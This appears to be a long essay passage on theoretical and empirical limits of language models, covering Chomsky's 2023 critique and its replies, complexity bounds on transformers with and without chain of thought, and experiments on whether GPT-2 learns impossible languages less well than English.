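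This was easy to check, but the essay reports no attempt to check it. A reader posted ChatGPT's answer in a MetaFilter discussion, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), 37 minutes after it opened. ChatGPT explained that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, which makes him difficult or impossible to communicate with. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI, also tested ChatGPT. He reports in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that it seemed to judge correctly from context whether the words were a whole sentence or the beginning of a longer one.

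These were single tries. In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks Chomsky's overall point is right, warns that ChatGPT is so erratic that single examples prove little for either side. Chomsky had also used the sentence in his books since the 1980s, so ChatGPT's training data may have included both the sentence and its explanation. A better test would use new sentences of the same form, such as "The bishop is too tired to argue with", and repeat each one many times. Nobody seems to have published such a test of this example, either on the ChatGPT of 2023 or on the models of 2026. Still, the correct answers show that a language model won't inevitably misread the sentence.

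The reasoning behind the prediction was weak in any case. Chomsky and his colleagues expected the misreading because the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". Very few English speakers can explain the rule that governs the example sentence, and Chomsky and his colleagues themselves say that a child builds a grammar unconsciously. If people can follow a rule without being able to state it, a program might too.

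Language models can also state some of the rules. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released later that month, for one violation of ordinary English grammar and one of universal grammar, the part that Chomsky takes to be innate. In *Nine Easy Pieces on Universal Grammar (UG) with GPT-4*, Harnad reports that it gave "She don't like apples" for the first and correctly identified the broken rule as subject-verb agreement. For the second it gave "Apples eats she", which is a poor example because a few human languages normally put the object first and the subject last, and in that order the sentence means that she eats apples.

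### Falling apples and explanation

Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the programs' deepest flaw is that they describe and predict but do not explain. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation also covers why the apple falls and what would happen in other circumstances. Any such object would fall because of gravity, and without gravity this apple would not have fallen.

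If they meant that a program can't produce such sentences, they were wrong, because the training text is full of explanations of gravity that ChatGPT could repeat or rephrase. They might have meant that the program doesn't understand the explanation it gives, but then no answer could refute them. The most interesting reading is that a language model can't come up with a good explanation that nobody has thought of before. Unlike the second reading, this one rules out a behaviour, and almost the same one that Deutsch ruled out. Like him, they describe thinking as conjecture and criticism, and they cite Popper's view that scientists want "powerful and highly improbable theories" instead of probable ones. Nobody could have settled this version by typing a question into ChatGPT in March 2023.

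The appeal to Popper doesn't show that language models must fail, because it confuses two kinds of probability. In Popper's sense, a theory is improbable if it claims a lot about the world and so could be false in many ways. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token. After the words "According to Einstein, apples fall because", the continuation "mass bends space-time" is quite probable as text, however bold the theory is.

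Chomsky and his colleagues also complained that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. Aaronson replied that any learner given false data will learn false things, including a person. He added that critics who condemn ChatGPT for wrong answers would condemn it equally for right ones. The essay gives this objection some support, because Chomsky and his colleagues call predictions made without explanations "pseudoscience" even when the predictions are correct. More accurate predictions alone would therefore not change their verdict on this point.

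### Creativity, constraint and moral judgement

Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars (make it habitable for people). ChatGPT summarised arguments on both sides and, when he pressed it, replied that as an AI it had no personal perspective. Chomsky and colleagues concluded that such programs are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". The programs either produce anything, ethical or not, or refuse to commit themselves. The authors' example of the first failure is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and misogynistic messages in 2016 after internet users fed it offensive material.

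If this is a claim about behaviour, it implies that no chatbot could defend a moral position with reasons and stick to it, while refusing to defend abhorrent ones. The Mars conversation is poor evidence for such a limit. Aaronson pointed out that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to stop ChatGPT from taking sides, because it was a consumer product. "The False Promise of ChatGPT" also says that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted it. Reluctance that comes from training doesn't show what the program would be unable to do if it were trained differently.

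Guerzhoy finds the passage vague enough to fit several kinds of argument. He thinks the charitable reading is that moral thinking isn't the sort of thing a language model could do, whatever text it writes. On that reading, the claim doesn't rule out any behaviour, so a chatbot that expressed firm, well-argued moral views wouldn't refute it.

### Learning too much from too much data

The essay's other two claims are about human language as much as about machines. One is that a child builds a grammar from "minuscule data", whereas ChatGPT was trained on hundreds of terabytes. This claim rules out only the possibility that a general-purpose learner could master a language from as little data as a child hears, and ChatGPT did not test that possibility.

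The other claim is that the programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language might make a sentence negative by putting "not" after its third word, whatever that word is. According to Chomsky, people's innate grammar keeps children from learning such a language in the normal way. It is odd to fault a machine for learning too much, but the claim is testable, because a model that found impossible languages harder to learn would refute it. The essay cites no experiments, but researchers have run several since 2024.

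In an email interview in April 2023, published by Mirfakhraie (2023) in *ChatGPT and human intelligence*, Chomsky called the amount of data language models use a minor flaw. He said even this flaw makes it absurd to look to them for insight into how children learn. The major flaw, he said, was that the models do just as well with impossible languages, so they can't explain how children learn even in principle. He compared them to a physicist whose theory lists things that happen and things that can't happen without distinguishing between the two.

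This scientific claim is separate from the engineering claim that models will misread sentences or give superficial answers. Most of Aaronson's post is about the engineering. He saw Chomsky as the intellectual godfather of a failed sixty-year effort to build machines that converse, who was now condemning the effort that had succeeded. After complaints, Aaronson added that he knew Chomsky had never worked on AI. Aaronson was more moderate on the scientific question. He thought language models had illuminated the part of the human language faculty that predicts what comes next, though clearly not all of it.

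One of Aaronson's readers objected that the essay was about what ChatGPT is capable of, not about its output, because ChatGPT only seems to interpret sentences. Aaronson answered that, by that reasoning, language models only seem to write working code and do students' homework. The reader replied that the difference between seeming to do something and doing it shows sooner or later, for instance when people need the program to care. This reply turns the objection back into a prediction of failure, but the reader didn't specify a task or a date.

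### Piantadosi and his critics

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi attacked the scientific claim in a 2023 paper, "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". He writes that machine learning has "subverted and bypassed the entire theoretical framework" of Chomsky's approach, a sentence that Mirfakhraie put to Chomsky. His main evidence is that language models write fluently about new topics without being taught any rules of grammar. The linguist Daniel Everett went further and said that ChatGPT had falsified the claim that learning a language requires innate principles.

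Everett is right if the claim is that no learner of any kind could pick up English without a built-in grammar, since one counterexample refutes that. But the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about learners with a child's limited evidence, so the same example doesn't refute it. Chomsky answered that neither critic seemed to know the research on how children learn. He cited experiments showing that very young children know much more grammar than their speech reveals, and Charles Yang's counts of the words that children hear. A few words are extremely common and most are rare, so a child seldom or never hears many informative combinations.

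Piantadosi also proposed that linguists treat trained models as theories of human language. Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied that they are poor theories, partly because they do not distinguish what is grammatical from what is merely likely. This is the old objection about "colorless green ideas", and it is stronger here because a theory of grammar has to make that distinction, even if a useful chatbot does not.

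Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz also wrote a reply in 2023. They repeated the point about data and added that a scientific theory must provide explanations that people can interpret, whereas a trained network provides only predictions. They also argued that researchers need a separate theory of what people can do before they can judge whether a model matches human abilities. They said we can learn roughly as much about human language from language models as we can about how birds fly from aeroplanes.

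The comparison is fair, but it also shows what Piantadosi got right. The first aeroplanes showed that flight doesn't require flapping wings, even though they didn't explain how birds fly. The demand for an interpretable explanation may also weaken with time. Researchers can study the inside of a network far more freely than they can a child's brain, and the digit pathways in *Modular Arithmetic* are a small example of what they can find. If they extracted a readable grammar from a network, linguists could test it as a hypothesis about people.

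Chomsky had a severe stroke in June 2023 that affected his speech, and he seems to have made no public statement about AI since. His position as of that spring depends above all on the claim that language models learn impossible languages just as well as possible ones, but he had offered no experimental evidence for that claim.

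## How much each argument would rule out, and what has been proved about transformers

Chomsky's and Penrose's claims have very little in common, although people call both limits of AI. If Chomsky's claim about impossible languages were true, language models would be worthless as theories of how children learn language, but they could still do every task people use them for. Penrose's claim would put some mathematics beyond any computer.

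### Five kinds of limit

Guerzhoy uses the theory of computation to sort arguments against language models. He distinguishes five claims that a sceptic might make about producing language as well as people do:

- It is uncomputable. No Turing machine could do it, so no language model could.
- It is intractable. A Turing machine could do it in principle, but the time needed would grow impossibly fast with the size of the problem.
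- It is unlearnable. A fast enough program exists, but a language model could not learn it from any feasible amount of data.
- It is beyond the network's capacity. No choice of parameters would make a language model do it.
- It is not a computation at all, so expecting it of a program is a category error.

Guerzhoy counts Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem as a claim that something is uncomputable. He divides the claims in the 2023 essay by Chomsky and his colleagues among three classes. Their prediction about "John is too stubborn to talk to" concerns the network's capacity, their remark about the child's "minuscule data" may concern learnability, and their passage on moral thinking reads best as a charge of category error. The class of a claim determines what evidence counts against it. If a network's output shows the correct interpretation of the sentence about John, that is evidence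 against a claim about capacity but not against a charge of category error.

The claim about impossible languages fits none of the five classes, because it faults the models for learning too much.

Guerzhoy doesn't discuss Deutsch, whose view is closest to the claim that human-level ability is unlearnable. Deutsch thinks the right program exists and an ordinary computer could run it, which excludes the first and last classes, and he offers no argument about running time or network capacity. He thinks training to a fixed objective is the wrong way to arrive at the program, so even unlimited data would not help language models. This is a stronger claim than the one about unlearnability in Guerzhoy's list.

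| Argument | What it denies | To which systems | What they could never do | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose, from Gödel's theorem | That mathematical understanding is computable | Any computer | Establish every truth of the form "this calculation never stops" that an ideal mathematician could | A mistake in the argument, but no finite set of test results |
| Penrose, on performance | That a computer can do without understanding | Any computer | Solve problems that require understanding | A solution to a problem that Penrose had accepted in advance as requiring it |
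| Deutsch | That training to a fixed objective can produce an AGI | Any program trained in this way | Create new explanations that are hard to vary, and choose its own problems | A program trained in this way that does so |
| Chomsky and colleagues, on "John is too stubborn to talk to" | That predicting text leads to correct syntax | Language models | Interpret such sentences reliably | Consistently correct answers on new sentences of the same form |
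| Chomsky, on the poverty of the stimulus | That a child's evidence is enough without innate grammar | Any general-purpose learner | Learn structure-dependent rules from the speech a child hears | A network that learns them from that much speech |
| Chomsky, on impossible languages | That language models can explain how people learn | Language models | Nothing | A network that finds impossible languages harder to learn |

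Penrose's argument from Gödel applies to the most machines and is the hardest to test. Improvements in AI capability bear most directly on Penrose's and Deutsch's claims about performance and on Chomsky's example sentence about John. They hardly affect the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, because a model that improves by reading more text moves further from the situation of a child, who learns language from much less.

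### Why Deutsch and Penrose cannot both be right

Penrose argues that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate, while Deutsch holds that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. If Penrose is right, universality is false, and the program that Deutsch hopes someone will write does not exist. If Deutsch is right, some program does exactly what Penrose's brain does when he proves a theorem, so the argument from Gödel must contain a mistake, whether or not anyone has found it.

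Deutsch's and Penrose's conclusions about language models are compatible, though. If Penrose is right that no program can think, then Deutsch is right that training can't produce one that does, but for a reason Deutsch rejects. They could also both be wrong about language models, if computers can simulate brains and training is one way to find a program that thinks.

Known physics favours Deutsch, but it can't settle his dispute with Penrose, whose argument relies on physics that nobody has discovered yet. Chomsky's argument doesn't depend on which of them is right, because his grammars are systems of mechanical rules that a computer can follow, and his complaint is about how the models learn.

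### What a transformer can do in a single pass

Deutsch, Penrose and Chomsky have not proved any limit specific to transformers, but computer scientists have. Their proofs compare a transformer to a circuit of simple gates. One kind, the threshold gate, outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its input bits are 1, so a single gate can check whether most of its thousands of inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

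*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth is the same for inputs of every length and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. A transformer layer does the arithmetic for all positions at the same time, and a threshold circuit of fixed depth can reproduce that arithmetic. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

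The proof assumes that the number of bits in each stored number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so an input of a million tokens gets twice as many bits per number as one of a thousand. Real networks are more limited, because they use a fixed number of bits however long the input is. Earlier proofs assumed infinite precision to show that transformers can compute anything a Turing machine can.

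Most theorists believe, but nobody has proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in a reasonable time. If they are right, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that this limit holds only for large enough inputs. A given network may still solve every system short enough for a person to type in.

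### Tracking a sequence of swaps

A card trick shows what the bound means. Lay five cards in a row in the order ABCDE. Swap the cards in places 1 and 2, then those in 2 and 3, 1 and 5, 3 and 4, and finally 2 and 5. The order changes as follows:

ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → ECADB → ECDAB → EBDAC

Each new order depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a model that writes down the order after every swap only has to apply one swap at a time, however long the list is. If the model has to give the final order immediately, it must combine all the swaps within a fixed number of layers. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), theorists widely conjecture that this problem lies outside TC⁰. If so, every transformer that has to answer immediately fails once the list is long enough. The number of cards matters because a circuit of fixed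 depth can use a mathematical shortcut when there are four or fewer.

But the list may have to be extremely long. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take 10 rounds and a million would take 20. If each round used two layers, a network with 100 layers could in principle handle 2^50 swaps, or about 10^15, in a single pass. This doesn't show whether training would lead a network to this method.

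A very simple device, the finite-state kind Chomsky analysed in 1956, can track the cards for inputs of any length with 120 states, one for each possible order. If the conjecture is true, a transformer without a chain of thought cannot do this. Yet a transformer can recognise the language aⁿbⁿ by counting, which no finite-state device can do. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that Chomsky's ranking of grammars suits machines that process symbols one after another, whereas a transformer processes them all in parallel. His 1956 proof therefore doesn't carry over to transformers.

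### How a chain of thought lifts the bound

The TC⁰ result does not cover a model that reads its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what such a model gains for an input of n tokens:

- A chain of about log n tokens adds little. Under standard conjectures, the model still can't always tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets.
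- A chain whose length is proportional to n lets the model imitate any finite-state device, including one that tracks the cards.
- If the chain may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of n.

The last two results depend on a construction in which the transformer simulates one step of a Turing machine for each token it writes. With no limit on the chain's length, the transformer could carry out any computation. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that very long chains probably need too much computation to be practical.

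In 2022 they had suggested that the bound might reveal a weakness of scaling itself. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the networks work in parallel, but the parallel design also keeps the computation shallow. Chain of thought avoids the problem by giving up some parallelism, since each token has to wait for the one before. This takes more time and money, but the models don't lose any abilities.

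A transformer may be able to express a method without learning it, as the computer scientist Haotian Ye points out in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. The article describes tests by Nouha Dziri and her colleagues in early 2023, in which GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. The TC⁰ bound cannot explain these failures, because threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length. The failures came from GPT-4's parameters, which better training could correct.

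Quanta Magazine also reports a proof from December 2024 that transformers with many layers cannot solve certain problems made up of many smaller ones. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture. Binghui Peng, one of the researchers behind it, says that larger models can solve much harder problems but will fail on harder ones still. People have the same limitation. Nobody can glance at a list of fifty swaps and say where the cards end up, but anyone can work it out with a pencil and enough time.

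### The claim that human-like AI is intractable to learn

Even if a network could run the right program, training might never find it. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

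Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a random situation, B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If one behaviour in ten would be human-like, for example, the program only has to choose a human-like one slightly more often than one time in ten. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success isn't negligible.

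The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem is to decide, given data from an unknown source, whether some short, fast program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. But an efficient method for the engineer's task would make it easy, because one could train a program on the data and test whether it beats chance on new examples. So no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades can be no more than a "decoy" of a human mind.

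Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof shows something narrower, because it requires the engineer's method to work on every source of data that a fast program could produce. These include sources built with cryptographic functions, whose outputs hide how they were made. Human behaviour is only one source, and it is highly structured. For example, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess.

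Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing the proof's situations and behaviours with photographs and their labels. The same proof would then show that no program could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test collection, which neural networks learned to do more than a decade ago. It would also rule out learning to distinguish dark images from bright ones.

This objection defeats the claimed proof. It was already well known that no efficient method can learn everything, and it doesn't follow that human behaviour can't be learned. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it can be. He thinks a repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for the biases that help particular networks learn particular things.

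van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail even their low standard. For written language this is hard to believe. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would guess the next one correctly one time in 50,000 by chance, and by the scaling law of 2020 a modest model is already about as uncertain as someone choosing among 11. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations become more complex without limit.

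In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy gives a more general reason to distrust arguments of this kind. Natural processes on Earth produced creatures that speak. If producing such creatures were intractable, then either an astronomically unlikely event happened here or theorists are wrong about which problems are intractable. The comparison is imperfect because evolution did not have to match an existing pattern of behaviour. Still, anyone who claims that human-level minds are too hard to produce has to explain how natural processes produced them.

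The objection doesn't apply to the 2024 paper's criticism of what van Rooij and colleagues call makeism, the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it. That criticism resembles Chomsky's point about the bees, and it could be right even if engineers succeed in building minds. According to a Radboud University news release, van Rooij and Guest have since warned psychologists against using AI systems in place of human thinking in their research. That advice doesn't depend on the theorem either.

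### Theorems about unavoidable errors

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models will always hallucinate, or give some false answers. One of its theorems uses a list of models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and a list of questions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It defines the correct answer to question sᵢ as something other than model hᵢ's answer, so every model on the list is wrong at least once.

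The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the truth depends on what the models answer, which is false for questions about chemistry or the capital of France. The correct answers are also computable, so some program that is not on the list gives all of them. People face the same limit, because nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?"

In a stronger version, every model fails infinitely often. The printed proof assigns question number k to model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it shows only one failure per model. Assigning the questions to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on repairs the proof, because each model then gets infinitely many questions.

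Another theorem concerns Turing's halting problem. Any program that always answers yes or no when asked whether other programs will stop gives infinitely many wrong answers. If it gave only finitely many, someone could correct them with a table, and the program and table together would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. This holds for every computer program that has to answer yes or no, with any harness. A program that may answer "I don't know" can avoid ever being wrong, but it will leave infinitely many questions open.

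People have not settled every such question either. For example, a program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since the eighteenth century whether such a number exists. The theorem would separate people from machines only if people could decide every case, and nobody has shown that they can. Penrose needs a weaker claim, that human mathematicians can go beyond any one program, but the theorem supports him only if his own argument for that claim works.

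Mohsin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn facts that have no pattern. If each answer is as random as a coin toss, knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next. People have this limit too, which is why they use telephone directories. Similarly, a model that can search a database doesn't have to memorise every entry.

Coveney and Succi have no theorem of this kind. They extrapolate from the loss, which they admit is an imperfect measure of error. Their calculations also suggest a more favorable view of the small exponents. They represent a text of 100 ten-letter words as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A standard numerical method that covers such a space with a grid has an exponent of about 0.002, so halving its error would take 2^500 times as many grid points. They estimate that halving a language model's loss takes a thousandfold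 increase in resources, which is modest by comparison.

Coveney and Succi suggest that the small exponents arise because a network distorts the statistical distribution of its inputs, which makes large errors more common and lets them accumulate. They call this mechanism likely but not inevitable. There is no comparable curve for people, so nobody can say whether human learning would do better by this measure. Their analysis also excludes reasoning models, so their conclusion doesn't apply to the kind of model responsible for much of the progress since late 2024. They say that the loss is an even poorer guide to how well those models perform.

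### Did the progress come from scaling or from the harness?

Gary Marcus accepts that the systems have improved, but in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* he tells the physicist Brian Greene that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from things other than scaling. He says developers play these down by calling them the harness, but "that harness is really symbolic AI". He means the loops, conditional instructions and Python interpreters of ordinary programming, in which explicit rules operate on symbols.

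Marcus bases this view on experiments he published in 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers that all ended in the same digit. They copied new numbers of that kind correctly but failed when the last digit was different. A child would see at once that the rule is to repeat the number. Marcus concluded that neural networks generalise well near their training examples but badly beyond them, and need to be supplemented with systems that handle abstract rules. Guerzhoy classes Marcus's argument as a claim about the capacity of networks or, on another reading, that symbolic reasoning is intractable for them at any size.

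GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC Prize's interactive environments showed that the harness matters. But a defender of scaling can point out that DeepSeek's R1 improved on V3 mainly through reinforcement learning, which changes the network's parameters, not the software around it. GPT-3 also learned to add without any tools.

Part of the disagreement is about what "scaling" means. If it means only ever larger pretraining runs, Marcus is right that recent progress, such as GPT-5, has depended on other things. But developers are still scaling the computing power they use for reinforcement learning and to produce each answer.

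The results on chain of thought also partly support Marcus, because they show one way in which a network needs help from classical programming. To write more than one token, every language model needs a loop that feeds its output back in, and that loop is a few lines of ordinary code. A transformer with the loop could in principle carry out any computation, while one without it probably can't track an arbitrarily long list of swaps. But GPT-2 had the same loop, so the loop can't explain why later models are better. A model can also use a Python interpreter to multiply any two numbers, but it still has to work out which numbers to multiply and why.

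The harness makes no difference to Penrose's argument, but it could be crucial to Chomsky's. If programmers gave a network a ready-made grammar, its success would not show that a child could learn a language without one. It is less clear whether the harness matters to Deutsch's argument. A harness that makes a model propose ideas and then tests them somewhat resembles conjecture and criticism, but so far programmers have usually chosen the test.

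## 2024 to 2026: can language models learn impossible languages?

Chomsky's claim that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones is easier to test than most of Penrose's and Deutsch's claims about machines. A researcher can invent an impossible language, train a network on it from scratch and compare the result with a network trained on English. The online version of Chomsky's 2023 essay with Roberts and Watumull links to one such experiment, though the essay describes none. Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, on English with partly reversed sentences or a scrambled vocabulary. They reported in 2020 that the networks still matched verbs to their subjects with high accuracy. But ChatGPT is a transformer, so it might have behaved differently.

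### How to make an impossible language out of English

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues used a program to turn ordinary English text into a series of impossible languages. The table shows their rules applied to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." The researchers worked with OpenAI's GPT-2, which splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf". Most of the rules move tokens rather than whole words.

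| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Put the tokens in a new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | Use the same scrambled order for all sentences with the same number of tokens | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | Reorder each group of three tokens in the same way | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
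| Even-odd shuffle | Put every other token first, then the ones in between | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Partial reversal | Insert R at a random place and reverse everything after it | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | Insert R and reverse the whole sentence | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Token hop | Remove the verb's ending and put S (singular) or P (plural) four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
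| Word hop | Do the same, but count four words | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

Each group of languages is compared with its own version of English. The version for the reversals has an R in the same random place but nothing reversed, so the unpredictable R raises the perplexity of both. The version for the hop languages puts the marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf."

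Kallini and colleagues consider all these languages uncontroversially impossible, but some are much further from English than others. A random shuffle has no word order to learn. The hop languages keep English word order and add one rule based on counting, which is the kind of rule Chomsky has in mind.

### Which languages GPT-2 learned less well

Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from scratch on each language. Their text came from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, roughly the amount available to an English-speaking child. They trained five networks per language, each from different random starting parameters, for ten to twelve passes through the text.

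In the first experiment they measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences of the language each network had learned. Clear differences appeared after about 500 of the 3,000 training steps. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, where smaller groups gave lower perplexity. The even-odd shuffle and the local shuffle in groups of three came closest to English, which had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages were much closer to the version of English they were compared with, and the hop languages differed only very slightly from theirs.

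Perplexity is a blunt measure for the hop languages, because it averages over every token and the counting rule affects only where the marker goes. The second experiment therefore measured the surprisal of the marker itself:

S(w) = −log₂ p(w | the preceding text)

A marker that the network gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that it gives a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. The marker's surprisal was lowest in the comparison language, where the marker directly follows the verb. The researchers also compared the marker's surprisal with that of the following token when the marker was left out. After "He clean", for example, a network that has learned the rule should give S a much higher probability than "his". This difference was also largest in the comparison language. The networks learned to predict the marker in the hop languages too, but less well,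 and they did better when the rule was based on counting tokens than on counting words.

The third experiment examined how the networks chose between the markers S and P. Kallini and colleagues ran a network on the same sentence with a singular subject and with a plural one, then copied the numbers at one layer and one position from the plural run into the singular run. If the network then predicted P instead of S, those numbers encoded whether the subject was singular or plural. In all three languages, this information stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer, then moved to the last position before the marker. The networks used the same method for natural and unnatural rules, but learned it sooner in the comparison language, after about 1,500 training steps.

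So GPT-2 small does not learn all these languages with what Chomsky and his colleagues called "equal facility". Kallini and colleagues think the reason is information locality, the tendency of words that help predict one another to stand close together. Transformers that predict the next token seem to have a bias towards this arrangement, and shuffling destroys it. Nobody programmed the bias into GPT-2 as a rule of grammar.

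### Whether the hard languages are just more complicated

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the hardest language was a random shuffle, which has no word order to learn. The next hardest, the fixed shuffle, has a different scrambled order for each sentence length, so a network has to learn many languages instead of one, which any learner would struggle to do. Several other impossible languages were almost as easy as English, including one based on Bowers and Mitchell's own work from 2020.

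Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who both worked on the 2024 experiments, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that this misrepresents the results, because every impossible language was harder for the models to learn than English. They are right about the direction of the differences, but many were small, as Bowers and Mitchell point out.

The random shuffle is poor evidence for either side. Even a perfect learner would have a higher perplexity on it than on English, since nobody can predict a random order. The fixed shuffle is more informative because a computer can reverse it exactly. The shuffled text therefore contains no more uncertainty than the original, and a perfect learner would do equally well on both, so GPT-2's difficulty comes from the way it learns. But Bowers and Mitchell could answer that any practical learner would have the same difficulty, in which case the difficulty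 is not evidence of anything specifically human.

They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which a learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, and they think the experiments only confirm this. However, the theorems don't determine which languages will be easy for a network, and English could have been one of the hard ones.

Their better argument is that if people can't learn reversed English, and GPT-2 learns it nearly as well as ordinary English, then GPT-2 lacks a human limitation, even though it fails on shuffled text.

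### How well people learn impossible languages

The argument depends on people having the limitation, but there is little evidence about whether they do. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, note that it would be deeply unethical to bring up children with only an impossible language. Experiments on adults are short, and the languages they already know affect the results. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) recount one of the earliest, which had a single participant, Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages. Researchers introduced him to Berber and to Epun, an invented language with impossible rules.

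In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults a version of Italian with impossible rules, based on word position. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the adults learned it about as accurately and as fast as real Italian. But brain scans showed that Broca's area, a region involved in producing speech, became less and less active as they worked with the impossible rules. This suggests that adults can learn such rules by treating them as a puzzle, without the mechanism they use for language. If so, accuracy alone can't show whether a learner, including a neural network, has a human-like bias.

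Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They consider it arbitrary to rank languages from less to more impossible, as Kallini and colleagues do, when nobody has explained what makes one language more impossible than another. The ranking helps describe what GPT-2 learned, but no comparable ranking exists for people.

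### Counting words and grouping them into phrases

Even the small gaps for the hop languages may be misleading. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, argues that the experiment compared the wrong pair of rules. Linguists have observed that human languages have many links between distant words that depend on phrases, and none that depend on counting. In "Will the dog in the corner bark?", for example, "will" belongs with "bark" however many words come between them. A fair test would therefore compare a rule that moves the marker by counting with one that moves it by phrases. The marker doesn't move at all in the 2024 comparison language, so GPT-2 may have done better on it simply because the marker was next to the verb.

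Both languages also form questions and make verbs agree with their subjects as ordinary English does, so comparing them can't show whether GPT-2 learns grammar based on phrases more easily than other kinds.

Hunter suggests a new language in which the marker comes after the verb's object. It would differ from the word-hop language in sentences like these:

- Counting: "He clean the bookshelf with glee S" and "He clean the bookshelf that is S messy"
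- Phrases: "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" and "He clean the bookshelf that is messy S"

If a network learned the second language better than the first, that would be much stronger evidence for a human-like bias. The experiment is hard to run because a program has to find the end of the object in millions of sentences, and linguists disagree about some cases. Kallini and Potts agree that phrases matter here and describe Hunter's pairs as candidates for future tests.

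Hunter's objection weakens the case that GPT-2 has a human-like bias, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 lacks one, because a comparison that can't detect a preference for phrases can't rule one out.

### Nine languages instead of one

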